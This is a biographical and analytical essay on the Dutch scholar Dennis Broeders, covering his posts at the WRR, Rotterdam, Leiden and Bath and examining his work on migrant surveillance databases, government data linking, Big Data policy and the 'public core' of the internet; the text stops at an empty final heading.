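# Dennis Broeders: career and main works, from Dutch policy research to a Leiden chair in global security and technology

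## Education, posts and present role

Dennis Broeders (born 1974) is a Dutch scholar who studies how states use and try to govern digital technology. He has been professor of Global Security and Technology at Leiden University since January 2021. Before moving to Leiden, he spent nearly two decades at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR in Dutch), an independent body that advises the government on long-term questions.

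Most records of Broeders's career come from him or from institutions that employed or hosted him: a CV, two inaugural lectures, staff pages and university news items. These sources are usually good enough for job titles. Relying on them matters more for his advisory roles, whose wording varies from page to page, and for a few dates that a reader can only infer.

### From Nijmegen to the WRR

According to the CV in his doctoral dissertation, *Breaking down anonymity* (2009), Dennis Broeders studied international relations at the University of Nijmegen and joined the WRR as a research fellow in 1999. The CV gives no graduation year for Nijmegen, and his own account is the only evidence that he studied there. In 2005 he became a part-time researcher in the sociology department of Erasmus University Rotterdam to write a PhD, while keeping his post at the WRR. *Broeders, Dennis*, an authority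 record in the University of Tübingen's criminology catalogue KrimDok, gives his occupation as "Soziologe" (sociologist), which simplifies this background.

The WRR describes its task as giving government and parliament science-based advice on issues with large long-term consequences for society and politics. The description appears in *Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid*, an entry on the site of INGSA, an international network for science advice. The council's advice is independent, though Broeders notes in his CV that it sits within the prime minister's department.

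People who "work at the WRR" may be Council members or staff. The crown appoints the Council's members, many of them established professors. In Staatscourant's *Besluit houdende benoeming van prof. dr. C.G. de Vries tot adviserend lid* (2014), a decree in the government gazette, for example, the king appoints an advisory member on the prime minister's nomination. Research fellows are staff in the WRR's office, under a director who is also secretary to the Council.

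A project coordinator runs the team behind a report, and a chairperson ranks above the coordinator. One WRR *Project team* page lists the sociologist Godfried Engbersen as chairperson and Meike Bokhorst as coordinator, and WRR's *Office* page lists Bokhorst among the research fellows. Another *Project team* page lists Mark Bovens as chair and also has a separate heading for coordinators. Bovens, a professor at Utrecht, joined the Council in January 2013, according to an author note at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln.

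Broeders belonged to the research staff, first as research fellow and later as senior research fellow and project coordinator. As a fellow he worked on reports about immigration (2001), decision-making in an enlarged European Union (2003) and social norms and values (2003). He then coordinated the reports on media policy (2005) and national identity (2007). His CV describes him as "responsible" for those two, which is fair for a coordinator but does not imply sole authorship. The WRR's *Werkprogramma 2015* (2015) describes a procedure in which the Council and the research staff discuss drafts in their regular meetings, and outside experts review the analysis along the way. The final report is the Council's advice to the government.

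### The doctorate, Berlin and Oxford

Broeders recalls in his acknowledgements that the PhD began with a conversation at the WRR's offices in The Hague with Anton Hemerijck, then the council's deputy director. Engbersen agreed to supervise and found him a place in the sociology department at Rotterdam. The second supervisor was Thomas Spijkerboer of the Free University of Amsterdam, whom Broeders thanks for a keen eye for the rights and wrongs of his central argument.

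In the summer of 2008 he was a visiting research fellow at the WZB, a social science research centre in Berlin, in the migration and integration department led by Ruud Koopmans. There he wrote the first full draft, which dealt with the digital surveillance of irregular migrants (people living in a country without legal permission) in Germany and the Netherlands.

Broeders defended the dissertation in Rotterdam on 15 May 2009, according to the formal title pages required by the university. These pages also name his supervisors and the other committee members, including Wim van de Donk, whom Broeders thanks as one of three people at the WRR whose flexibility made the PhD possible.

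He stayed at both institutions afterwards. When he went to Oxford as a visiting fellow in 2011, the Oxford Internet Institute introduced him as a senior research fellow at the WRR and a postdoctoral researcher in sociology in Rotterdam. He had just coordinated the project group behind the WRR's March 2011 report on "iGovernment", its name for a government shaped by flows of linked information between agencies. At Oxford he planned to use the concept to study other technologically advanced countries. The host institution recorded his Oxford stay, but the evidence for Berlin is his own account, which Oxford and Leiden later repeated.

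"Sociologist" is a fairly accurate label for Broeders in these years. He did his doctorate and postdoctoral work in a sociology department, and he based the opening of his first inaugural lecture, in 2015, on Georg Simmel, a founder of the discipline. But the label leaves out his first training, which is closer to the international security he works on now, and the policy job he held throughout.

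### The special chair in Rotterdam

Erasmus University next appointed Broeders to a special chair as professor of Technology and Society. The Dutch title is *bijzonder hoogleraar*, which Leiden translates as "professor by special appointment" and Rotterdam as "endowed professor". The holder lectures, does research and supervises doctoral students like any other professor. The chair's legal basis differs because a body outside the university has to establish it, and in some cases that body also pays for it.

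At Rotterdam, the outside body behind an endowed chair often has little to do. Erasmus Magazine's *Endowed professors are an endowment to the university* counted 213 endowed professors among the university's 475. For 141 of them, the outside body was the Erasmus Trustfonds, which dates from 1913 and founded the university. The fund establishes the chair but neither pays for it nor chooses who holds it. Erasmus Magazine's *Endowed professorship in Rotterdam is primarily 'policy device'* also treats the fund's role as a legal formality, with the university choosing and funding the professor. The exceptions include a group of part-time "network" professors who keep a main job elsewhere. One of them told Erasmus Magazine that he worked one day a week for the university and four for the consultancy that financed his chair.

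Broeders seems to be a mixture of the two. He stayed at the WRR, as a network professor would. But in his inaugural lecture, *Het geheim in de informatiesamenleving* (2015) ("The secret in the information society"), he thanked the university, the Trustfonds and the WRR for their confidence in him, and then the WRR's chairman and two of its directors for supporting the chair. Most likely, the Trustfonds established the chair and the WRR supported it with time or money. He didn't say in the lecture who paid, so it is unclear whether his chair fits the usual description of a special chair as a post financed by an outside sponsor.

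The start date also has to be inferred. Dutch professors often give their inaugural lecture well after they start, and Broeders gave his on 30 October 2015. In his closing words he told his colleagues that the first year of the professorship had already flown by, which puts the start around the autumn of 2014. Leiden University's *Dennis Broeders*, his English profile page there, lists him in the Rotterdam chair until 1 November 2018. A four-year term would fit both dates, but it is inferred from them, not documented.

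### Leiden and the United Nations talks

Leiden first recruited Broeders to lead The Hague Program for Cyber Norms and gave him a full chair later. In *Broeders wants to establish a centre of excellence for Emerging Technology*, a Leiden University interview from the start of his chair, he recounts that Bibi van den Berg, Leiden's professor of Cybersecurity Governance, asked him to lead the programme while he was still at the WRR. Cyber norms are the mostly non-binding international rules about what states should and should not do with digital means. He was the programme's senior fellow from 2018 to 2020, according to the biographical note in his Leiden inaugural lecture, *Addressing the elephant in the room* (2023). He was also associate professor of Security and Technology in those years, if the affiliation in KrimDok is right. The exact date he left the WRR is unclear, but it was probably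 in 2018, when he started at Leiden and his Rotterdam chair ended.

The programme belonged to the Institute of Security and Global Affairs (ISGA), the part of Leiden University in The Hague where he has worked ever since. ISGA is part of the university's Faculty of Governance and Global Affairs and has research groups for cyber security governance, intelligence and security, and diplomacy. In the Leiden University interview, Broeders calls it young and fast-growing, and one of the few places in Dutch academia where he could fit, because its researchers routinely deal with policymakers and ministers. His employer published the interview, so praise is to be expected, but the reason he gives is consistent with what he had done since 1999.

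Leiden University appointed Broeders full professor of Global Security and Technology retroactively from 1 January 2021 and announced the appointment somewhat later. He gave his inaugural lecture, on cyber intelligence operations, on 31 March 2023. Sources that date the chair to 2023 are probably using the date of the lecture.

Between 2019 and 2021 he was also a member of the Dutch delegation to two United Nations bodies that negotiated cyber norms, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG). The note in the Leiden lecture says he served "as an academic advisor". University of Bath's *Global Chair Professor Dennis Broeders (Leiden University)* describes him as an adviser to the GGE itself and to the cyber dialogue between China and the EU, whereas Leiden University says only that he provided input into those processes.

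Broeders advised the Dutch government's negotiators; the United Nations did not employ him as its expert. The evidence for this role is his own biographical note, published by his university, rather than a document from the Dutch foreign ministry, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. In 2021, while the two negotiations were still under way, he published an assessment of them in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. His role affects how to read that article, because it gives the view of someone with access to one delegation, which is both an advantage and a limitation.

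Two other projects overlapped with the chair. Broeders was joint principal investigator and project coordinator of EU Cyber Direct (2021 to 2024), which supports the European Union's cyber diplomacy. He also became principal investigator and senior fellow of The Hague Program on International Cyber Security (2022 to 2025). The dates come from the note in the 2023 lecture, so the end years were still plans at the time.

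The University of Bath made Broeders a "Global Chair" for the academic year 2023/24. This was a one-year visiting post rather than a second professorship, and Leiden University's *Dennis Broeders appointed 'Global Chair' at University of Bath* (2023) describes him as one of four visiting professors who would come regularly. Bath also confirms the appointment, and confirmation by a second institution is unusual among his posts. The politics and management departments hosted him, and he was to help Bath develop a new Institute for Digital Security and Behaviour. Bath's proposed programme included doctoral workshops, a class on cyber intelligence for master's students, a workshop on digital sovereignty in March 2024 and a public lecture.

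### His position in late 2026

The latest records of his position are two Leiden profile pages, as they stood in May 2026. Both list him as professor of Global Security and Technology at ISGA and senior fellow of The Hague Program on International Cyber Security. This seems safe to repeat for late 2026, although the programme was due to run until 2025. Either it has continued past its first term or Leiden has not updated the title.

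The Dutch version of Leiden University's page *Dennis Broeders* still introduces him as coordinator of EU Cyber Direct, while the English version leaves the project out of his titles. The English version looks more recent. It mentions the Bath post in the past tense, so someone must have revised it after the summer of 2024, and the Dutch biography doesn't mention Bath at all. His EU Cyber Direct role was also due to end in 2024, so he has probably stopped coordinating the project, though the Dutch page could still be right if the project was extended.

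Pages of this kind can list old job titles. Broeders's page at Amsterdam University Press, *Dennis Broeders*, still lists him at the WRR and in the Rotterdam chair, about eight years after he left both. The press published *The public core of the internet* (2015).

Leiden also lists side positions for him, but it names the organisation for only one, a seat on a strategy sounding board at SIDN, the foundation that runs the Dutch .nl internet domain. Another is membership of an "Independent Advisory Board". This could be the advisory board of Bath's new institute, which he told Leiden University in 2023 he expected to join after his year there, but the entry has too little detail to confirm this.

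## The doctoral study of digital surveillance and irregular migrants

Broeders's first major piece of research was his doctoral dissertation, *Breaking down anonymity*, which Amsterdam University Press published as a book in 2009. It is about internal migration control, the workplace checks, detention and expulsion that a state uses to deal with irregular migrants inside the country. Governments in northern Europe stepped up this control from the 1990s on, because stronger borders had not kept irregular migrants out. Broeders asks whether their main aim also shifted from keeping irregular migrants out of jobs and benefits to identifying them so that they could be expelled, and how much databases had to do with the change.

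### Cases and material

Broeders chose Germany and the Netherlands as "most likely" cases. He reasoned that if digital surveillance of irregular migrants did not develop there, it would probably not develop elsewhere in the EU. Both countries were reluctant to see themselves as countries of immigration, and both had helped found the EU and the Schengen group, which abolished border checks between its members. They were also rich welfare states with informal economies, estimated at 13 to 16 per cent of national product, where irregular migrants could hope to find work. Their large professional bureaucracies, which routinely checked people's papers against other agencies' files, probably matter most for his argument. He passed over Italy as a "least likely" case and conceded that Denmark, France or Sweden would have been just as interesting.

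Broeders worked from policy documents, official statistics and existing research, including NGO reports and studies commissioned by ministries. He did not interview officials, because there were too many agencies, access was difficult and Germany divides the work between the federal government and the states. He warns that government statistics also serve to justify government policy, and says his material can show which way policy is moving but not how effective it is. Nobody knew how many irregular migrants there were. The Dutch statistics office put the Dutch figure between 46,000 and 116,000, and guesses for Germany ran from 100,000 to a million.

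### Two logics of exclusion

The book rests on a distinction between two ways of excluding someone. Broeders calls the first "exclusion from documentation". The state requires papers and registration for work, housing and benefits, and refuses both to anyone without a right to stay. Employers and officials then ask everyone for papers and turn away those who lack them. They only need to know that the person does not belong. The Dutch Linking Act of 1998, for example, made social benefits, housing and education depend on residence status. The government assumed that people who could not get work or help would not stay long.

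The second logic, "exclusion through documentation", is about expulsion and requires far more information. A state can expel people only if another country accepts them as its citizens, and that country will usually require proof. So the authorities have to establish that a person has no right to stay, connect that person to a legal name and nationality, and obtain a travel document. Broeders borrows a term from the sociologist John Torpey to argue that the state has to "embrace" irregular migrants, by registering them, before it can expel them.

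A woman who overstays a tourist visa in the Netherlands, for example, needs a tax and social security number to work legally, and for that she needs a residence permit and an entry in the population register. She has neither, so an employer who follows the rules turns her away, whoever she is. If she then finds work off the books in a greenhouse and labour inspectors catch her, they fine the employer and she loses the job. Under the first logic, the case can end there, with her still in the country.

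Under the second logic, the police detain her after she has thrown away her passport, and she gives a false name. Officials search their files but find nothing, because many of the files contain only names, dates and physical descriptions. They interview her, perhaps test her language, and present her to the embassies of countries she might come from. If no embassy recognises her, nobody will issue a travel document, so she can't be expelled and is likely to be released after months in detention.

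If the consulate took her fingerprints when she applied for the visa and stored them in a European database, the police can match them and find the application without her help. They then have her name and nationality, and know which embassy to approach with the evidence. But identifying her doesn't guarantee that the embassy will cooperate. Broeders mentions Ethiopia, which refused to cooperate, and China, whose formal requirements often made return impossible in practice.

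### The three European databases

In 2009 the last step of that example was still a plan, because the Visa Information System (VIS), which was to hold the fingerprints and application details of everyone who applied for an EU visa, was not yet running. Two older systems, the Schengen Information System (SIS) and Eurodac, were already in use. SIS lists missing objects, such as identity documents, and people, whom Broeders describes as primarily irregular migrants. Eurodac holds the fingerprints of asylum applicants aged fourteen and over. Member states use it to work out which of them has to handle an asylum claim, and preventing irregular migration later became a second aim.

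The databases roughly match the ways people become irregular migrants. Eurodac can help identify someone whose asylum claim failed, and the VIS can help identify someone whose visa ran out. Neither would help identify a person who crossed the border unseen and never applied for asylum or a visa, unless the authorities had registered that person before.

Broeders sees a practical reason for building such systems at European level, since a person may have left traces in any member state. He also takes seriously the political scientist Virginie Guiraudon's less flattering explanation, "venue shopping", in which ministries take their plans to the EU because parliaments and courts at home would obstruct them. The two explanations are compatible, and he doesn't choose between them.

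### What the Dutch and German figures show

Broeders's figures show a large investment in control and a fall in deportations, in which officials physically remove someone from the country.

| | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace controls | 3,700 inspections (2003), 11,026 (2006) | 79,269 people checked (2003), 423,175 (2006) |
| Places in immigration detention | 45 (1980), 3,310 (2006) | about 2,250 (mid-2000s) |
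| Deportations | 12,015 (2002), 7,765 (2006) | about 35,000 (2000), 13,894 (2006) |

Labour market enforcement provides good evidence for the first logic. The Netherlands increased its number of inspectors from about 80 in 1999 to 180 in 2006. From 2005 it fined employers €8,000 for each illegally employed worker, up from an average of €980. Germany had been adding inspectors since the 1980s, although part of its increase may come from a reorganisation in 2004, when the customs service took over all these inspections. But when the European Commission proposed in 2007 that member states inspect 10 per cent of companies, the Dutch foreign ministry calculated that this would take 930 inspectors, and the government opposed the target. Both countries also left private households, where many irregular migrants clean or care for children, almost unchecked.

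There is much less evidence that workplace checks served to identify and expel people. Arrests under the Dutch labour law for foreigners made up around 1 per cent of all recorded arrests of irregular migrants, though the police probably booked some workers under other laws. The Dutch government dropped a plan to let labour inspectors investigate identities. One exception was the Westland, a greenhouse district near The Hague. In 2003 inspectors and police together checked 760 workers there and found 161 irregular migrants. The police reported expelling about four in five of them, but they took part in only 15 per cent of the Westland team's checks that year.

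The Dutch investment in detention stands out. Immigration detention grew from 9 per cent of Dutch prison capacity in 1999 to 18 per cent in 2006, while in Germany it was under 3 per cent. German law allowed detention for up to eighteen months, though the average stay was about six weeks. Dutch law set no maximum. The average stay in 2000 and 2001 was 36 days, but some people were detained for well over a year.

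Long detention seldom ended in expulsion. In a Dutch sample of 400 detainees, the authorities expelled 67 per cent of those they held for less than three months and 19 per cent of those held longer. The easy cases leave first, so the difference doesn't prove that long detention causes failure, but it does suggest that the later months achieve little, at an estimated cost of €35,000 for each successful expulsion. Broeders therefore thinks that detention had two functions. In the first weeks it worked as a "factory of identification". After that it mostly kept people off the streets and perhaps deterred others, though he admits that the deterrence is speculation.

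Broeders argues that deportations fell while spending rose mainly because of missing papers. German officials estimated that they had to obtain travel documents for 30 to 40 per cent of asylum seekers in the mid-1980s, and that by 2002 some 85 per cent arrived without documents. In the Dutch sample, 88 per cent of detainees had no usable papers. Broeders acknowledges that asylum applications in Germany were also falling steeply, which left fewer rejected applicants to expel. The raw deportation totals are therefore a poor measure of success.

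The share of detainees whom the authorities expelled would be a better measure, but estimates of it differ. The Dutch immigration service reported 60 per cent for 2005, while Anton van Kalmthout, who led the study of the 400 detainees, put it below 40 per cent. Estimates for Germany range from 60 to 80 per cent.

Broeders also reads the fall in expulsions as a reason for governments to invest even more in identification. That is plausible, but it makes his thesis hard to refute with expulsion figures, because a rise would also have supported it, as evidence that the new policy worked. Governments' investments in fingerprint databases, special police units and a Dutch agency devoted to returns are better evidence of the shift.

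He argues that this has a consequence for citizenship. An irregular migrant of unknown nationality is hard to expel, but also has no consulate to turn to. For the expelling state, a person's citizenship matters mainly for identifying which country has to take that person back, and the rights that normally come with it hardly matter. In the title of the last part of his concluding chapter, he asks whether breaking down anonymity marginalises citizenship.

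### How far the argument reaches

Lukas Verburgt (2011), in *How to Hide from Existence*, a review for the philosophy journal *Krisis*, praises the book's sober attention to actual policy but finds the choice of countries circular. Broeders picked Germany and the Netherlands because they were likely to show the second logic, and then used them as evidence for it. This criticism is only partly fair, because the two countries could have failed the test, and on the labour market they more or less did. But the design can't support a claim about Europe. If the shift had been absent in the two countries most likely to show it, that would have been evidence against it everywhere. Finding it there shows that it can happen in rich, well-organised states, but is little evidence that it happens in Italy or Greece.

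Verburgt also finds the two logics hard to tell apart. Broeders first says that they make radically different demands on a bureaucracy, and later that they need roughly the same infrastructure. He distinguishes them more by their aims than by their means. The same workplace check can serve either logic, depending on whether the inspectors stop at fining the employer or go on to identify the worker. The distinction therefore holds, but applying it requires knowing what happened to the worker afterwards, which the official statistics tend to leave out. For this reason, Verburgt's best complaint is that missing numbers leave part of the shift unproven.

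The gaps are sometimes large. German detention figures count the people in custody on 1 January of each year. On that count Berlin never had more than 18 detainees, yet Broeders cites official figures showing that its 340-place detention centre took in 5,676 people during 2002. Police figures are no easier to interpret. Dutch arrests of irregular migrants nearly doubled between 1998 and 2004, while the number of suspects without legal residence in Germany fell by more than half between 1996 and 2005. The end of the asylum peak explains much of the German decline, but the decline hardly suggests a growing effort by the police.

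Finally, Verburgt objects that the book leaves citizenship and the reliability of biometrics unexamined. He overstates the case on citizenship, which Broeders emphasizes in the chapter on detention. Verburgt's objection about biometrics is fair, because Broeders notes that governments assume the body does not lie but says little more about it. Verburgt mentions the film *Illégal*, whose main character has burned her fingertips so that officials cannot check her prints.

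Broeders expected governments to make wider use of the databases for identification, and EU law has moved in that direction. The VIS started in 2011, and its founding regulation allows a fingerprint search to identify someone who has no right to stay. Since 2023 member states have had to enter their return decisions in the SIS. The Eurodac Regulation of 2024, which set June 2026 as its starting date, lists identifying people staying illegally among the database's purposes. It also adds facial images and lowers the minimum age to six. Broeders was right about what the databases are for, but these laws don't show whether the databases lead to more expulsions.

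## Advisory reports on government data and the internet

In his dissertation, Broeders studied government databases that targeted foreigners. At the WRR he worked on the data the Dutch state holds about everybody, and later on the technical core of the internet. The WRR studies went to ministers as official advice, and his contribution varies from text to text.

### Authorship at the WRR

The WRR's online catalogue, *Publications*, lists four series: reports to the government, policy briefs, investigations and working papers. Reports to the government give the views of the whole Council. They include the early reports Broeders worked on, which covered immigration, media policy and national identity. Policy briefs and English editions are more likely to name their writers.

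| Dutch report | Broeders's role | English versions |
|---|---|---|
| *iOverheid* (2011) | Coordinator, under Council member Corien Prins | Book by five authors, with Prins first and Broeders second |
| *De publieke kern van het internet* (2015) | Head of the project team | Book and policy brief under his name alone |
| *Big Data in een vrije en veilige samenleving* (2016) | Coordinator, under Council member Ernst Hirsch Ballin | Policy brief by three authors and article by six, with Broeders first on both |

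The report on the public core is the easiest to attribute to Broeders, because he led the team. He worked with the research fellows Erik Schrijvers and Lisa Vermeer, and Council member Mark Bovens also took part. The other two reports are joint work, and it is safer to credit their arguments to the team than to Broeders.

### iGovernment

The WRR presented *iOverheid* to the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, on 15 March 2011. In *iGovernment*, the English edition published that year, Prins, Broeders and colleagues argue that Dutch politicians misunderstood what they were building. The politicians thought in terms of "eGovernment", a collection of separate digital services such as online permit applications, while agencies had begun to share and combine the data behind those services. The citizen service number let agencies match records about the same person, and a set of basic registers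 gave them all the same names and addresses. For example, someone who applied for benefits gave their details once, and the municipality and the social insurance agencies shared a digital file.

Besides providing services, the government also came to use linked data for care, such as an index of children at risk, and for control, such as exchanging passenger and bank details to prevent terrorism. Together, these data flows made up the iGovernment of the report's title.

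Nobody had decided to build the network of linked government systems as a whole. Ministers and members of parliament debated each system or link separately, and each time security and efficiency tended to outweigh privacy, freedom of choice and accountability. The benefits of a new link are easy to name, while its harm to privacy may look small. The harm adds up as the links multiply, but the politicians never debated the combined effect.

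The case of Ron Kowsoleea shows how errors in government records can harm a person. A criminal posed as Kowsoleea, whom the police and other agencies then recorded as an offender. Officers raided his house and arrested him at Schiphol Airport, and he received repeated court summonses. Correcting such an error in one file does not correct the copies elsewhere, and no single authority seemed to have overall responsibility for the police files. He was still suffering the consequences when the team wrote about him.

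A single case can't show how often this happens. Prins and colleagues also cite a study that found errors in 7.3 per cent of the addresses in Amsterdam's population register, but nobody knew how many of these were fraud rather than simple mistakes.

The team attaches "warning flags" to sharing information in a network, combining it into new profiles, and using it to intervene before anything has happened. All three practices distance the official who acts on a record from the one who made it, which makes mistakes harder to notice. The team wants agencies to show people what they hold about them, help them correct it, and eventually delete some of it.

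It also proposes new institutions. A standing committee would judge new systems by their effect on the whole and report to parliament. An "iPlatform" would show citizens the data flows, and an "iAuthority" would handle citizens' problems and take binding decisions.

The team leaves the limits of iGovernment to politicians. It asks them to weigh security and efficiency openly against privacy and freedom of choice, but gives them no standard for doing so. A minister could follow the procedure and still approve every data link. The proposal therefore depends heavily on the iAuthority, because a body with binding powers could have ordered agencies to correct Kowsoleea's records.

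In *Brief van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2016), a letter to parliament, the Dutch Minister of Security and Justice still distinguished between the government's service, care and control tasks, and cited *iOverheid*. But the Netherlands did not set up an iAuthority. In *Opgave AI* (2021), by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, the WRR again recommended a new coordinating body, this time for artificial intelligence.

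### Big Data and the security services

The minister's letter was the cabinet's response to another report that Broeders coordinated, *Big Data in een vrije en veilige samenleving* (Hirsch Ballin, Broeders and colleagues, 2016). The cabinet had asked the WRR for advice on big data, security and privacy in May 2014, and received it on 28 April 2016. The report covers the police, the judicial authorities, the intelligence services and the fight against fraud. In it, "Big Data" means large quantities of data from different sources, which software searches for correlations to support decisions about groups or individuals.

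Their main proposal follows from a mismatch between this method and data protection law, which concentrates on collection. An agency must have a specific purpose before it gathers personal data, and may gather only what that purpose requires. In Big Data work, however, analysts often discover what the data are useful for only after combining them.

Suppose a tax office, a municipality and a benefits agency have each collected their data lawfully. An analyst links the files and finds a combination of characteristics that often goes with fraud. The software puts a family that fits the pattern on a list, and an inspector visits them. Rules on collection do little to protect the family from outdated records, data skewed by earlier inspections that singled out people like them, a pattern that is often wrong, or an inspector who trusts the result without checking it.

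In a policy brief that Broeders wrote with Schrijvers and Hirsch Ballin, the WRR (2017) called for a shift from regulating data collection to regulating analysis and use. *Big Data and security policies*, a six-author article from 2017, covers the same two phases. The report recommended that agencies be responsible for the quality of their data and algorithms, and that they set acceptable margins of error. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, it also called for strict enforcement of the ban on automated decisions, action against semi-automated ones, more transparency, and better access to the courts for citizens and civil society organisations.

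The cabinet accepted the main argument. In the letter, the Ministry of Security and Justice agreed that existing law focused on collection and that the government should strengthen the rules on analysis and use. It kept the existing requirements for collection but refused to tighten them, because doing so would prevent many of the potential benefits of Big Data. This made the WRR's argument convenient for the government. If stronger rules on analysis come late or not at all, agencies can keep expanding their use of data while citizens gain little in return.

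Many of the specific commitments were cautious. The minister thought the impact assessments in the EU's new data protection rules made separate reviews of Big Data projects unnecessary. He promised to investigate wider access to the courts and ways for judges and regulators to inspect algorithms. Agencies would be encouraged to publish the purpose of their analyses and the datasets they used, except where this would make the analysis less effective.

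The sharpest disagreement was over terrorism. The WRR advised using Big Data first for problems that recur in a regular pattern, and thought data mining was probably ineffective for preventing attacks. In an invented example where 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning an attack, a method that finds 99 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

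In an annex to the letter, the Dutch government replied, without giving figures, that European services had combined large amounts of communications data, uncovered hidden networks and arrested a number of possible members of ISIS. The two sides may also have been discussing different tasks, since tracing who is in contact with whom differs from picking unknown attackers out of a whole population by their characteristics.

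In the annex, the cabinet also defended SyRI, a system that linked data from municipalities, the tax service, the labour inspectorate and two benefits agencies to find possible fraud. The WRR had used SyRI as one of seven case studies, and the cabinet thought the description needed correcting. The cabinet called SyRI a good example of what the WRR wanted, because a law already governed how officials could analyse and use the data. Officials had to investigate each risk alert before anyone could impose a penalty.

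In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI was unlawful because it violated the right to respect for private life, as Prins and colleagues record. The cabinet had adopted the WRR's language and applied it to this system. A law on data analysis is not enough if its safeguards are too weak, and the ruling supports the WRR's call for better access to the courts.

### The public core of the internet

The WRR's report on the internet went to the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, on 31 March 2015, about two weeks before a global conference on cyberspace in The Hague. The English book, Broeders's *The public core of the Internet* (2015), argues that states should leave alone the parts of the internet on which everything else depends. These include the TCP/IP protocols, which divide data into packets and deliver them to the right address, and the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names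 into numerical addresses. They also include the routing protocols that networks use to find a path for the packets, and various technical standards. They do not include websites or anything people publish on them.

Broeders calls this core a global public good. In economics, a pure public good is one that everyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish for others. He concedes that the internet does not meet this definition, since access costs money and Egypt's government shut down networks for several days in 2011. But the engineers who built the core designed it to include everyone and kept adding capacity, so he classes it as an "impure" public good, like other infrastructure.

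One state's interference can harm all users because they depend on the same technology. Suppose an intelligence agency finds an unknown flaw in widely used software and keeps it secret to spy on a foreign ministry, instead of reporting it so that the manufacturer can repair it. Every user remains exposed, including citizens of the agency's own country, and criminals may find the same flaw. Building secret access into commercial equipment or weakening an internet standard has much the same effect.

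Broeders also objects to states that use the core to control what people do online. Governments and courts may order providers to block a website through the DNS, for example to protect copyright, and these blocks can also affect innocent sites. He distinguishes this governance *using* the internet from governance *of* the internet, which aims to keep the network running. The distinction is useful, but the harm isn't always equally global. A weakened standard affects users everywhere, while users abroad may never notice a block that one country's providers impose.

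He proposed an international standard that would make the main protocols a neutral zone, in which governments may not interfere for the sake of their national interests. He wanted diplomats to promote it at the United Nations and in regional organisations, and to involve large internet companies and "swing states" that had not yet chosen a side on internet governance. He thought this was urgent because he expected many more states to acquire, within a few years, the cyber capabilities that only a few great powers then had.

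### From proposal to international texts

Koenders helped launch the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of experts and former officials, in February 2017. That November, the commission published its own norm for the public core. The norm was that states and others should not intentionally and substantially damage the general availability or integrity of the core, or knowingly allow such damage.

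The commission's norm covers more actors than Broeders's, including companies, criminals and other non-state actors, but it forbids much less. It applies only to intentional and substantial damage, whereas he had wanted to keep governments from interfering at all for national ends. An agency that quietly exploits a flaw while the network keeps running could argue that it has complied.

The European Union came closest to Broeders's wording. A recital of its 2019 Cybersecurity Act describes the public core as "its main protocols and infrastructure, which are a global public good", a phrase that also appears in his book. The act gives ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the task of supporting the core's security, but it does not prohibit member states' intelligence services from doing anything.

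At the United Nations, the OEWG and the GGE, where Broeders advised the Dutch delegation, both reached agreement in 2021. In their reports, states supported the idea of protecting the general availability and integrity of the internet but did not adopt the term "public core". The GGE treated the internet's technical infrastructure as a possible form of critical infrastructure, which states should not damage under an existing norm. The norms are voluntary, and neither body created a way to check whether states follow them.

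The proposal therefore changed what governments were willing to write down, a considerable success for a report from a national advisory council, but there is far less evidence that it changed what they do. In 2019, the same year as the Cybersecurity Act, Russia passed its "sovereign internet" law, which provides for central control of internet traffic and a national domain name system. Broeders had warned about this kind of fencing-off. Restraint by intelligence agencies would be hard to detect, since they don't announce the flaws they decide not to use.

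### Sovereignty and national security

In his book, Broeders keeps the neutral zone small, so that states may still regulate what happens on the internet as long as they don't damage the technology underneath. This is his answer to a government that could object that the zone would take away part of its jurisdiction, since the cables, providers and users on its territory fall under its own laws. He also argues that protecting the core is an "extended national interest", because every state whose economy depends on the internet needs it to work.

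That answer is most convincing for deliberate disruption, because hardly any connected country would benefit from it in the long run. It is less convincing to governments that use the DNS or routing for censorship, which may accept a less reliable internet in exchange for control.

National security is the harder objection. Intelligence agencies use the flaws and hidden access that Broeders wants them to give up, and an agency that stops cannot be sure its rivals will too. He proposes separating network security from national security and making different organisations responsible for each. Technical emergency teams look after the whole network, somewhat as public health services look after a population, while intelligence agencies and armies put their own state first. The separation would make the conflict visible inside a government, but someone would still have to decide which side wins.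 The harm from an insecure internet is spread over everyone, which makes it harder to point to than the particular secrets an agency has obtained.

Broeders has kept working on these problems, according to Leiden University's list of his publications. In a 2017 article, he tried to align the protection of the public core with state sovereignty and national security. His 2021 assessment of the UN talks covered the "(im)possibilities" of addressing the public core there, alongside election interference. In 2024, he and Arun Sukumar argued for a governance framework to protect global internet infrastructure. A framework demands more than a rule of restraint, and the original norm needed something like it because it relied on states to police themselves.

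### The 2021 report on AI

On 5 November 2021, about three years after Broeders had moved to Leiden, the WRR presented *Opgave AI* to the Dutch prime minister. Prins and colleagues call AI a "system technology", comparable to electricity or the combustion engine, because it will spread through the whole economy and society in ways that nobody can fully predict. Three of the six authors had worked with Broeders before: Prins on iGovernment, Bovens on the public core, and Schrijvers on both the public core and Big Data. There is no sign that Broeders had any part in this report. He is not listed among the authors, the other project staff and readers they thank, or the roughly 170 outside experts they consulted, and he does not appear on the WRR's *Project team Artificial Intelligence* page. The English edition, *Mission AI*, names only Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers as authors.

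## Research at Leiden on cyber security, intelligence and AI

When Broeders became professor of Global Security and Technology, ISGA's research groups all dealt with technology, but none of the institute's chairs took emerging technology as its starting point. Broeders told Leiden University in 2021 that he would use the new chair to study how cyber operations, 5G, quantum computing and AI affect the balance of power between states. He explained that every state wants an advantage from such technologies, but no state becomes safer if all of them pursue one at once, so they often need agreements and rules.

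In the same interview he said he wanted to build a leading European centre on emerging technology and security. He thought Europe had few such centres, while American commentators were easy to find.

In his inaugural lecture Broeders thanked a core team of five colleagues, and the group has organised conferences and expert seminars and published regularly in academic journals. He also thanked the cyber task force of the Dutch foreign ministry for supporting the research. The ministry has therefore supported research on diplomacy in which it takes part. It is hard to say whether Leiden now leads Europe in this field, because the evidence comes from the group and its university and includes no comparison with other centres. The work has stayed closer to cyber security than the 2021 plans suggest. For example, Leiden University's list of his publications has no title on quantum computing.

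### The inaugural lecture

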